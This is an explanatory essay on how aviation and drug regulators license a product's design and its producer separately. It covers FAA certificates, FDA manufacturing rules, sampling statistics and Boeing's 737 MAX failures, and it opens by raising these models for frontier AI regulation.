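# Licensing the product and the producer separately: aviation, medicines and frontier AI

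## Why license a product and its producer separately?

Paired licensing requires a company to have both a product approval and an organization license before it may supply a product. A product approval means the regulator has found the design acceptable, whether that design is an aircraft type or a drug. An organization license means the regulator has found the company fit for the work, and the regulator can later limit or withdraw the license. Aviation and medicines are both regulated this way. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs and separately approves the companies that build and fly them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a new drug and also the plant that will make it.

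The FAA's *Certification* page describes three separate approvals. Type certification approves the design of an aircraft and its parts. Production certification approves a company to manufacture duplicates of that design, based on its personnel, facilities and quality system (the written procedures the company uses to control design data, suppliers, production, inspection and correction). Airworthiness certification then clears an individual aircraft to fly.

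### Design, production and operation

Three questions lie behind these documents. Is the design safe? Can this firm reproduce it faithfully? Can this firm operate it safely?

Engineers assess whether a design is sound through analysis and tests on a few units, and drug companies do so through clinical trials. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the federal transportation statute, the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. To issue a production certificate, the FAA has to find only that each duplicate will conform to the type certificate, and it does not reassess the design.

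Operation is licensed separately because a sound, well-built airplane can still crash if its crew is untrained or its engine is neglected. An airline therefore needs its own certificate, which the FAA grants under the U.S. Code if it finds that the applicant "properly and adequately is equipped and able to operate safely". Medicines have no exact counterpart to the airline. Doctors, pharmacists and hospitals put drugs to use, and in the United States the states issue most of their licenses.

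Conformity, the match between a unit as made and the approved design, links the judgment of the design to the judgment of production. Evidence about a design applies to the units sold only if production is controlled so that those units conform. Test pilots fly a few prototypes, which the FAA inspects to check that they match the drawings. What the pilots learn applies to the five-hundredth airplane only if that airplane matches the drawings too. Likewise, the results of a clinical trial on a few thousand patients apply to later patients only if their tablets are the same as those in the trial.

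One reason to license a product and its producer separately is that a design is not tied to one factory, nor a factory to one design. The FAA's *Production Certificates* page explains that a firm may apply to manufacture someone else's design if it holds the rights under a licensing agreement, and that each production certificate comes with a record of the products its holder may build. The holder cannot transfer the certificate to another company, which makes sense because the certificate is a finding about a particular organization. The two judgments can also go out of date at different rates, since a design stays the same until someone changes it but a factory can lose its best inspectors in a month. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a process in which a manufacturer applies for both certificates at the start, and a type certification board and a production certification board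 then meet separately.

### Four combinations

Since design and production can each be good or bad, there are four cases.

In the ordinary case, both the design and the production are good. For example, a headache tablet contains a well-understood drug at a safe dose, and the plant keeps to that dose in every batch.

A product can be well designed but badly made. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures*, a review of 21 years of FDA enforcement reports, includes the recall of a lubricant eye ointment contaminated with the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. A clean batch of the same ointment would have been acceptable.

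When a product's design is bad but its production is good, the manufacturer copies the design fault into every unit. The two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, are examples. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

A pill with a bad design and bad production would harm patients at its labeled dose and also vary in strength from tablet to tablet. The two faults are worse together than separately because the bad production makes the bad design harder to detect. When patients fall ill, their doctors cannot tell whether the labeled dose harmed them or a tablet was too strong. The plant has to make consistent tablets before anyone can measure what the labeled dose does.

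The remedies also differ. The ointment maker has to withdraw the affected lots and fix its production line, but it can keep the formula. A design fault in an airplane has to be corrected in every aircraft of the type, and even a perfect factory audit would not have found it.

### Why testing finished units cannot replace control of the process

Testing a factory's products cannot replace inspecting the factory when faults are rare, because a regulator would have to test a very large number of units to be likely to find one.

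Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the vials in a large batch carry contamination, and that a laboratory picks $n$ vials at random and never misses contamination in a vial it opens. Each vial is clean with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one bad vial is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the vials are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, this gives $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The batch passes more than four times out of five. Testing more vials helps, though slowly when the fault is rare:

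| Share of vials contaminated | 20 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Real tests are about this weak. In its 2004 guidance on aseptic processing (filling sterile containers with sterile drug in a controlled environment, without sterilizing the sealed product afterwards), the FDA notes that a 10,000-unit lot with 0.1% of its units contaminated would pass a 20-unit sterility test 98% of the time. The same test would catch a lot with 10% contamination about nine times in ten, but a plant with that much contamination would have problems that are obvious without a sterility test. To have a 95% chance of catching the 0.1% lot, a laboratory would have to open roughly 2,600 of the 10,000 vials, and the opened vials could not be sold.

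The same limit applies to testing tablets. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. By the formula, if 2,000 tablets in the batch were faulty, the sample would miss all of them nine times in ten.

Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a batch is clean. If one batch in ten has 1% of its vials contaminated and the other nine are clean, the chance that a given batch is bad is 10% before the 20-vial test and still 8.3% after the batch passes. A failed test is nearly conclusive unless the laboratory contaminated the sample, so the FDA treats any positive result as a serious manufacturing problem that the firm must investigate. Larger samples distinguish good batches from bad ones more reliably, but, as *Guidance on the requirements for the development of microbiological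 criteria* notes for food, no sampling plan separates them perfectly.

The FDA argued in the *Federal Register* that nobody can in practice prove a whole lot sterile without destroying every article in it, so assurance of sterility comes mainly from validating the process, with support from tests on finished units. Validating a process means showing by experiment, before relying on it, that it does what it should. For a steam sterilizer, the firm loads the chamber as it would in normal production, puts temperature sensors and spores of known heat resistance in the places that steam reaches last, and runs the cycle. Engineers can then calculate how likely a microbe is to survive in a unit from the measured heat and the rate at which spores die. The FDA's 2004 guidance asks for a chance of one in a million or lower. To support that figure at 95% confidence from finished units alone, a laboratory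 would need about 3 million clean results in a row.

Process knowledge makes the remaining tests better too. The formula assumes that bad vials are scattered evenly through the batch, but often they are not. Contamination tends to follow a stoppage on the line or a worker reaching into the filling area, so the FDA advises firms to take samples at the beginning, middle and end of a run and around any such event. A firm can sample around these events only if it records when they happen.

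American drug law treats every drug made in breach of the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules as "adulterated", even when nothing is wrong with the drug. These rules are the legal standards for how firms make, test and record medicines. The FDA usually advises patients to keep taking such drugs. Recalls can rest on the same reasoning. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures* counts 106 sterility-related citations from 2019 to 2025, of which 33 concerned firms that had not properly investigated alarming readings from their monitoring of air, surfaces and staff.

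Airplanes are few enough that the FAA could inspect each one. A company with a type certificate but no production certificate may build for up to six months while the FAA inspects every aircraft. The agency warns of delays because it has few inspectors, and it normally stops after six months. A company with a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates for its aircraft without any further showing. The FAA in effect inspects the company instead of each aircraft, but this makes it depend on records that the company itself writes.

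### License, certificate, registration and inspection

People use these four words loosely, and they carry very different force.

A license is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It lets a regulator stop a firm, because the regulator can refuse the license, attach conditions to it or take it away.

A certificate records a finding, and whether it works as a license depends on the law around it. A company that loses a voluntary quality certificate from a private auditor may lose customers, but it can keep operating. The FAA's certificates work as licenses. Under 49 USC 44709, the FAA may reinspect a production certificate holder at any time, and may amend, suspend or revoke the certificate when safety and the public interest require it.

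Registration puts a firm on a list, so the regulator knows who is doing what and where, and can send inspectors to the right address. By itself, registration does not mean the regulator has judged the firm competent, and it gives the regulator no power to stop the firm unless the law allows removal from the list.

An inspector who finds a filthy filling room can close it only if the law gives them that power. According to the FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Regulations*, the agency's staff determine during review of a new drug whether the firm has the facilities, equipment and ability to make it, so a bad factory can hold up the drug at that stage. The agency has less power once the drug is on sale. It can warn the public, but it needs a court order to seize the drugs or make the company stop its violations. By its own account, it also cannot force a company to recall a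 drug, although companies usually agree to do so.

Regulators can also fine a producer. A production certificate holder that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate faces a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft, but only action against the production certificate stops the production line.

### The question for frontier AI

Several 2026 proposals for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, invoke the FAA or the FDA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, likens AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. He wants regulation modeled on agencies like the FAA, with mandatory testing and a government power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. These measures resemble a type certificate. But the FAA can issue nine kinds of certificate under the U.S. Code's *Issuance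 of certificates* section, several of them for companies, and the FDA assesses the factory as well as the drug. Amodei's proposal also covers the company, since he would require developers to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report safety incidents. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) that governments could license the computing cluster, the training of the model or its deployment, under one license or several. He thought that rules for deployment alone would come too late for some risks, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured cluster during training.

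## How does aviation certify the design, the factory, the aircraft and the airline?

Suppose an American company wants to build a new airliner. Before an airline can carry passengers on it, the FAA has to issue a type certificate, a production certificate, an airworthiness certificate and an air operator certificate. The certificates may go to four different holders, because one firm can build another's design and a leasing company can own the airplane.

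### The type certificate

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, covers the first three certificates. Any interested person may apply for a type certificate, and the FAA does not first examine whether the applicant is a competent design company. The application needs only a three-view drawing and some basic data. The design must meet the safety standards in force on the date of the application. An airliner application lasts five years. A company that takes longer must either start again under the standards then in force or ask for an extension. With an extension, the design must meet the standards of a date no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

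If a design has an unusual feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra standards for that design. For a whole new class of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, the FAA has to assemble the standards from its rules for other classes, which can take years. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that involves repeated exchanges between the FAA and the designer over which standards should apply, and large amounts of reliability data. At a House hearing in December 2025, the subcommittee's chair said that nobody yet had a type certificate for an electric air taxi.

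The company then submits the type design, test reports and calculations. The type design consists of the drawings and specifications, the materials and processes that determine the structure's strength, and the limits on how long parts may go without inspection or replacement. Before the FAA tests anything, the company has to show that the test aircraft matches the drawings and that workers built it using the specified processes.

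The company's own pilots fly the airplane first, and the FAA receives a report signed by the test pilot. Flights to show that the airplane is reliable must total at least 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The company must stop testing if its pilot is unwilling to fly one of the tests.

The applicant is entitled to the certificate if the FAA finds that the design meets the standards and that no feature makes it unsafe. The FAA can accept a design that misses a standard if something else about it provides an equivalent level of safety. The holder may then apply for a production certificate and obtain airworthiness certificates and approval for replacement parts. It can also transfer the design's certificate to another company after notifying the FAA.

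A type certificate has no expiry date, but the holder keeps some duties. Part 21 lists 13 kinds of dangerous event, including engine failures, brake failures and fires caused by a system fault. The holder must report a defect within 24 hours of concluding that it has caused one of these events. If the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, it can require the holder to submit a design change.

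The FAA can amend, suspend or revoke any of the four certificates. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates accidents. An appeal puts the order on hold unless the FAA has declared an emergency.

### Changing an approved design

Manufacturers often modify an existing airliner instead of designing a new one. When the FAA (2000) rewrote its rules for design changes, it cited a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones.

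A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. A company can get such a change approved under a method that the FAA has accepted, before it submits any data. Every other change is major, and the company must show that the change complies with the standards. The holder of the type certificate can ask for an amended certificate or for a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate and approval of the change. Anyone else needs a supplemental certificate. For example, a firm that converts used airliners into freighters can hold one for the conversion without owning the original design.

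Under the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the agency first asks whether a change to a certified product is "substantial", meaning so extensive that the agency would have to investigate nearly the whole product again. A substantial change needs a new type certificate. For any smaller major change, the company normally has to show that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the latest standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) removed an earlier requirement to show this for the whole changed product.

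The company can use older standards in four situations:

- the change is not "significant"
- the change does not affect the part in question
- the latest standard would not add materially to safety
- meeting the latest standard would be impractical

The older standards can be as old as those in the existing design's certificate, except for some later rules the FAA has applied to older airplanes too. A change is automatically significant if the airplane no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together with earlier ones, which makes it harder to pass off a large change as a series of small ones.

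If the company later lengthens its airliner to add seats and the FAA finds the change significant, the longer fuselage would have to meet the latest standards. So would the areas it affects, perhaps including the emergency exits and the brakes. A warning system that the change does not affect could still follow the standards that applied when the company first sought approval, even if they were thirty years old. The company proposes which areas the change affects, and the FAA decides whether to accept the proposal.

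The FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee in 2024 to advise it. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends judging whether a change is substantial by comparing the resulting airplane with a designated reference design, and creating a process for public comment on exceptions for impracticality. It also proposes that the FAA stop counting later revisions of the standards when deciding whether a change is significant. The committee rewrote one of its earlier definitions after a joint working group of foreign and American regulators warned that the definition could reduce the number of changes classed as significant.

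### The production certificate

A company may build airplanes under a type certificate alone for six months. The FAA's *Production Approval Procedures* (2025) describes how the agency moves during that time from inspecting every airplane to relying on the company. As inspectors work, they review the company's quality system piece by piece. Once they find a piece satisfactory, they only spot-check the parts it covers and concentrate on the pieces that still have problems.

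To apply for a production certificate, a company must hold the type certificate, a supplemental type certificate or a license to use either. It sends the FAA a quality manual and a document that explains who is responsible for quality and how they relate to the rest of management. The document must name an accountable manager, who has authority over all production under the certificate, confirms that the procedures in the manual are in place and serves as the FAA's main contact. This prevents a company from giving responsibility for quality to someone who cannot stop production.

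The quality system must have these 15 elements:

| Element | What the company's procedures must do |
|---|---|
| Design data control | Ensure that workers use only current, correct and approved design data |
| Document control | Do the same for the quality system's own documents |
| Supplier control | Ensure that supplied parts and services conform, and provide for reports of faults found after delivery |
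| Manufacturing process control | Keep each process to the approved design |
| Inspection and testing | Check parts against the design and flight-test each aircraft, unless it leaves for export unassembled |
| Measuring equipment | Calibrate the tools that inspectors use |
| Inspection status | Record which parts have passed which checks |
| Nonconforming parts | Separate them, let only authorized people decide their fate and make scrap unusable |
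| Corrective and preventive action | Remove the causes of actual and potential faults |
| Handling and storage | Prevent damage and deterioration |
| Quality records | Keep them for at least 5 years, or 10 for critical components |
| Internal audits | Check the company's own compliance and report to the manager who can correct it |
| In-service feedback | Process reports of failures and help the design's holder to address them |
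| Quality escapes | Analyze and correct cases in which a nonconforming part has left the system |
| Release documents | Select, train and remove the staff who sign them, if the company issues its own |

Several of these elements exist because the factory is expected to make mistakes. For instance, the company needs a procedure ready for a quality escape, which is a bad part that has got past every check.

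The FAA adopted this common list in 2009, as manufacturers were spreading their work across suppliers around the world. Many companies objected that the requirements would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and would not measurably improve safety. The FAA kept the common quality system but dropped a related plan to make manufacturers mark every component, which commenters said could cost small businesses more than $1 billion. It replaced that plan with a looser rule on identifying parts that leave the factory. The agency acknowledged that it had not based the looser rule on a record of accidents caused by poor marking. It argued that accidents come from chains of events, and that interrupting any one of those events might prevent the accident.

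The FAA plans a first audit of the factory within 30 days of acknowledging the application. A production certification board then makes its own evaluation, with specialists in areas such as airframes, propulsion, manufacturing and flight testing. The board also visits some suppliers, because the company is responsible for what they deliver. It presents each problem to the company at a final meeting and cannot recommend a certificate until inspectors have seen the corrections and found them satisfactory.

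The certificate comes with a production limitation record, which lists the type certificate number and model of each product and the date the FAA authorized its production. To build another model of airliner, the company has to apply to add it, and the FAA audits the company again as appropriate but does not normally convene a new board.

The company must also tell the FAA immediately about any change to its quality system that may affect the inspection, conformity or airworthiness of its products. The FAA's examples include restarting production after an unusually long stop, cutting production significantly, and reducing or reassigning many of the quality staff. These events don't change the airplane's design, but they can make the factory worse at building to it. The company must get approval before it moves the factory.

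Since 2024, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) has also required most applicants for a production certificate to have a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards and controlling risks before they cause an accident. A quality system, by contrast, checks only that the airplane matches the drawings. The company must set a safety policy, assess risks, check that its controls work and train its staff. The safety policy must now include a code of ethics, according to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes*. The FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* says the agency acted partly on an order from Congress and a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. Vertical Mag's *FAA issues final rule mandating SMS for part 135 operators* (2024) reports that U.S. airlines had been under the same mandate since 2018.

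A new applicant can get its certificate before its safety management system is working. The FAA's inspectors only have to confirm that it has submitted a plan for one, and they approve the plan and check the system separately. Existing organizations covered by the rule had one to three years to develop theirs, depending on what they do, according to the FAA (2024). Applicants that make only parts, or that rely only on a supplemental type certificate, are exempt.

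### The airworthiness certificate

The registered owner or the owner's agent applies for the airworthiness certificate. An airplane is airworthy if it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An old airplane can conform to its approved design and still be unsafe to operate because of a worn-out brake.

How much the owner has to show depends on who built the airplane and whether it is used or imported. If the builder has a production certificate, the owner need show nothing more, although the FAA may still inspect the airplane. If the builder has only a type certificate, it must sign a statement of conformity, and the FAA must inspect the airplane and agree. A used airplane needs an inspection comparable to the one some smaller aircraft get every 100 flight hours, followed by a finding from the FAA. For a new import, the country of manufacture certifies conformity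 under an agreement with the United States, and the FAA also makes a finding.

Even with a production certificate, the company must flight-test each airliner it delivers assembled, using an FAA-approved procedure. From time to time, FAA staff also arrange test flights at the factory to check that the airplanes still perform as specified in the type certificate.

The airworthiness certificate passes to the new owner when the airplane is sold. It remains effective only while the airplane stays on the U.S. register and its maintenance and alterations follow the rules, so neglected maintenance can end its effect without anyone revoking it. The airline is responsible for most of the maintenance, so the airplane's safety no longer depends on its manufacturer alone.

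### Delegation

The FAA delegates some of these findings to private persons, as federal law allows. For example, a production certificate holder can have a qualified employee designated to inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) goes further by authorizing the company as a whole, which then runs a unit of its own staff to make regulatory findings.

Part 183 of the FAA's regulations governs ODAs. An ODA unit follows an FAA-approved procedures manual and may perform only the functions in its authorization. Depending on the company, the unit's staff might find that part of a design complies with the standards or issue airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft. The company pays them, but they act for the FAA when they make a finding, so the company must give them enough authority to do the job and make sure that conflicting duties or pressure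 from colleagues do not interfere with it.

The case for delegation is that the company's engineers know the airplane best and the FAA has few people. But a unit member who delays a delivery also delays their own employer's revenue. An approved manual cannot remove that conflict, so the arrangement depends on whether the FAA checks the unit's work and whether staff can resist their managers. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating compliance findings on an airliner's critical design feature until the agency has reviewed and validated the company's assumptions about human factors, such as how quickly a pilot will react to a failure.

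The FAA can withdraw a delegation more easily than a certificate. It can rescind a delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, but to revoke a certificate it must first make a finding on safety and the public interest. A manufacturer that loses delegated powers can keep its factory open while FAA employees make the findings it used to make. This happened when Boeing lost its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which the FAA began to restore in 2025.

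Congress is also considering a bill on delegation for air taxis. Inman and colleagues write that it would make the FAA publish guidance on who may act for it and on which compliance findings are routine and which are "safety-critical". A Senate committee passed an amended version in July 2026.

### Europe's license for the designer

In the United States, the company that designs an airliner needs no license as a designer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), by contrast, normally requires a design organization approval before it will grant a type certificate for an airliner, though designers of some simpler products can use lighter procedures. The rules for this approval are in Subpart J of the EU's Part 21, which is a separate law from the American regulation with the same number.

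EASA examines how the organization designs and checks its work. The applicant must have a design management system that covers safety management and design assurance. Under design assurance, the organization controls its designs and design changes, shows that they meet the standards, and has someone independent check the evidence before it declares that the design complies. An engineer therefore cannot be the only person to check their own stress calculation. The organization must also monitor whether staff follow the procedures, and it must control the design work it gives to partners and subcontractors.

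The applicant describes all this in a handbook. It also tells EASA about the qualifications and experience of its managers and of the people who make decisions that affect airworthiness. EASA looks at whether the technical departments have enough experienced staff, whether those staff have the authority to do their jobs, and whether the departments coordinate. These checks don't cover whether a factory can build the design accurately, so the manufacturer needs a separate production organization approval. If a different company holds the design, the two must have an arrangement that gets the correct design data to the factory.

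The approved designer gains privileges that save EASA work. It can classify its own changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones within its scope. EASA can also let it approve some kinds of major change. It cannot issue its own type certificate for a new airliner, because EASA must still find that the design complies.

Under both a European design approval and an American ODA, company engineers can approve things without asking the regulator each time. Legally, ODA staff exercise powers delegated by the FAA, whereas the European company uses privileges that belong to its own approval. An American company can also design an airliner without an ODA and leave all the compliance findings to the FAA.

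Under the European approach, the regulator can act when a design organization deteriorates. If experienced engineers leave, for example, EASA can restrict the organization's approval before anyone finds a fault in an airplane. The FAA has moved slightly in this direction since 2024 by also requiring a safety management system from type certificate holders that license their designs to other manufacturers. It still does not assess a design organization before the organization applies for a type certificate.

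### The air operator certificate

An airline needs more than an airworthiness certificate for its airplane before it can sell tickets. Inman and colleagues note that for airline service, the airplane must generally have a standard airworthiness certificate in the transport category, the class for airliners. The airline itself needs an air operator certificate, which the FAA calls an air carrier certificate. It also needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation, which reviews its management, finances and record of obeying the law.

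The FAA certifies a new airline in five phases:

1. Before applying, the airline meets the FAA's inspectors and explains what it wants to fly and where.
2. It submits a formal application with its manuals, a schedule and the names of its managers.
3. In the design assessment, inspectors check whether its written procedures for flying, training and maintenance would comply with the rules if people followed them.
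4. In the performance assessment, they watch whether people do follow them.
5. The FAA issues the certificate and the operations specifications, which set out what the airline may do.

In the performance assessment, the FAA tests the airline as an organization. The airline must fly proving tests without paying passengers, normally for at least 100 hours if the type of airplane is new to this kind of service and at least 50 hours if other airlines already fly it. Inspectors can see whether dispatchers, mechanics and pilots work together at the airports the airline will use. In an evacuation drill, cabin crew must open half of the main exits and have the slides ready within 15 seconds. The type certificate already covers whether the slides work, so the drill tests whether this crew can use them.

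An airline must normally have five full-time managers: a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. The FAA sets minimum experience for some of these jobs. A first-time director of operations, for instance, needs recent experience supervising large-airplane operations. The airline has ten days to tell the FAA of any change or vacancy in the five jobs. A production certificate holder names only one accountable manager, but an airline's managers have to cover flying, maintenance and the inspection of that maintenance. The chief inspector should not approve maintenance work just because it is behind schedule.

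An airline's operations specifications limit what it may do, as the production limitation record limits what a factory may make. They list the types of aircraft the airline may fly and identify each aircraft by registration and serial number. They also cover the airports, areas and kinds of operation the FAA has authorized, and matters such as maintenance limits. An airline that flies one type well still needs the FAA's approval to add another, and it cannot carry passengers on an airplane that is not on its list, even if the airplane is airworthy.

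The FAA can amend the specifications without taking away the certificate, so it can remove one type of aircraft or one kind of operation and let the airline continue with the rest. It normally gives the airline at least seven days to comment, but in an emergency it can act at once. If a scheduled airline stops a kind of operation for more than 30 days, it has to notify the FAA at least five days before it resumes and be available for a full re-examination during that time.

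## What did Boeing's failures show about design and production certificates?

Boeing's 737 MAX has failed in both design and production. Two of the airplanes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, because of a fault in the approved design, which the factory had followed correctly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX because workers had left out four bolts that the approved design required.

### The crashes and the type certificate

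The crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 346 people. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) attributes them to software Boeing had developed for the new 737 Max.

Boeing added the software to keep pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift. The software relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the airplane and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor read too high, so the software pushed the nose down, and pushed it down again after the pilots pulled it back up.

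Test flights were unlikely to reveal the fault, because the software caused no trouble while the sensor worked. Engineers have to look for such faults in a safety assessment, where they work out how each part could fail, how likely that is and whether the crew could cope. The type certificate relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing had not tested their responses with all the warnings that a false reading sets off in the cockpit, and its pilot manuals did not mention the software.

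The FAA missed this partly because it had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees in the company's ODA unit. Boeing also gave the software more power to move the tail late in development, and the FAA's engineers did not fully understand the change until after the first crash. Even honest engineers are badly placed to question the company's assumptions about pilots if they share those assumptions.

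The FAA would have depended on Boeing for information even without delegation. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decide what training pilots need. The two represented Boeing in dealings with the FAA, so ending delegation would not have removed the problem.

The production certificate did not help, because every new MAX matched its design drawings. The FAA grounded the MAX, and Boeing had to change the software on every airplane before it could carry passengers again.

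In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. This was an odd response to a design failure, since issuing those certificates does not involve judging the design. Unlike EASA, the FAA does not license designers, so it had no such license to restrict. It could have cut back the work on designs done by Boeing's ODA unit, but the unit kept its overall authorization, which the FAA (2025) renewed for three years.

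### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law added requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). It also limited the delegation of critical design features. Together, these changes address the specific mistake in the MAX's approval.

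The law also tries to protect members of ODA units from interference by their employers. In September 2022 the FAA told companies to report any allegation of such interference. *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing did not have to track the key details of each allegation until it published a new manual more than nine months later. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations the auditors reviewed, taking an average of 335 days each.

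The FAA approved two more versions of the 737 MAX in 2026, the MAX 7 in August and the MAX 10 in October. For each, it issued an amended type certificate and updated Boeing's production limitation record, so both the design approval and the production certificate had to change before Boeing could build the new model for sale.

The FAA (2026) said its review of the MAX 7 took almost a decade. Its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting. Before approval, Boeing had to update the flight-control software and the alerting system, and redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. For the MAX 10, Boeing flew nearly 1,000 test flights and added an enhanced angle-of-attack system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls that model the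 first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law.

A longer review is not necessarily a better one. The anti-ice fault is a more useful sign of a better review, because it held up both approvals until Boeing had a new design. Nobody can know whether the FAA would have insisted on a new design before the crashes.

The MAX 10's approval also triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, one year after the approval the FAA will stop issuing first airworthiness certificates to any MAX whose design lacks two safeguards or their equivalents: an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Three years after the approval, airlines may not fly a MAX that lacks the upgrades. The deadlines fall in October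 2027 and October 2029. Congress is using the airworthiness certificate to force a design change on models that already have a type certificate.

### The door plug and the production certificate

On January 5, 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug came off at 14,830 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant received minor injuries.

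NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) sets out the investigators' account:

1. On September 18, 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that others could repair rivets on the fuselage. Nobody made the required record.
2. Workers closed the plug the next day. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for particular technicians, but none of them was at work.
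3. The four bolts that hold the plug in place were missing after this.
4. Because there was no record of the job, no quality inspector checked it.
5. Over the following flights the plug moved upward a little at a time until it came off.

Boeing's quality system had a procedure for every stage of the work, but the inspection depended on workers recording what they had done, so a single omission from the record also meant that their work wasn't inspected.

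The FAA also missed the missing bolts, and delegation to Boeing cannot explain why. According to the dates DOT OIG gives, only FAA employees had been able to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX since November 26, 2019. Boeing delivered the Alaska airplane at the end of October 2023, so an FAA employee must have cleared it to fly without the bolts. Cabin wall panels cover the plug in a finished airplane, so an inspector at the end of the line would have had little chance of seeing the mistake.

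The NTSB gave the accident's probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. It also found that the FAA had been ineffective in making Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how workers removed parts. The NTSB judged Boeing's voluntary safety management system inadequate and found that the FAA had not formally overseen it. After the accident, Boeing's chief financial officer said that for years "we prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory" over doing the work right.

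### Why hundreds of audits did not prevent it

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency found violations in Boeing's control of manufacturing processes, handling and storage of parts, and control of products. It withheld the details because of a continuing investigation.

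Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* repeats the audit figures that The New York Times obtained. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37%, and Spirit failed 7 of 13. Each audit examined one aspect of production, so 37% is not the share of airplanes with a defect. There is no published rate for another manufacturer, or for Boeing in an earlier year, to compare it with. Still, the FAA's administrator said the problems went beyond paperwork to matters such as how workers managed tools and the order in which they did jobs.

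Boeing had held its production certificate all along. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when its rules required only 54, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general still judged the agency's oversight ineffective.

One reason was that the audits covered little of Boeing's production. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if 300 audits over three years had each examined a different process, they would have covered only about 4% of them, and some of the audits were at suppliers. Inspectors chose what to examine largely from their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor when they visited. They rarely arrived unannounced and mostly worked the weekday first shift, although Boeing does some jobs only on other shifts.

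The FAA also could not learn much from its audits. Its database recorded which process an inspector had examined only if the inspector found a violation, so managers could not tell which processes nobody had audited, or what share of audited processes had failed. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant produced the most rework, but inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed the plant's risks.

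Inspectors then treated most violations as isolated mistakes. They recorded 107 problems with inspection and testing at the 737 plant over the three years and classed only 3 as systemic. One "isolated" problem was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every airplane. The FAA did not require Boeing to find the root cause of an isolated violation. When Boeing did supply root causes, the FAA sometimes accepted poor ones. At least three times, it accepted "institutionalized inertia" at a supplier as the root cause, along with corrective actions that dealt only with inspection.

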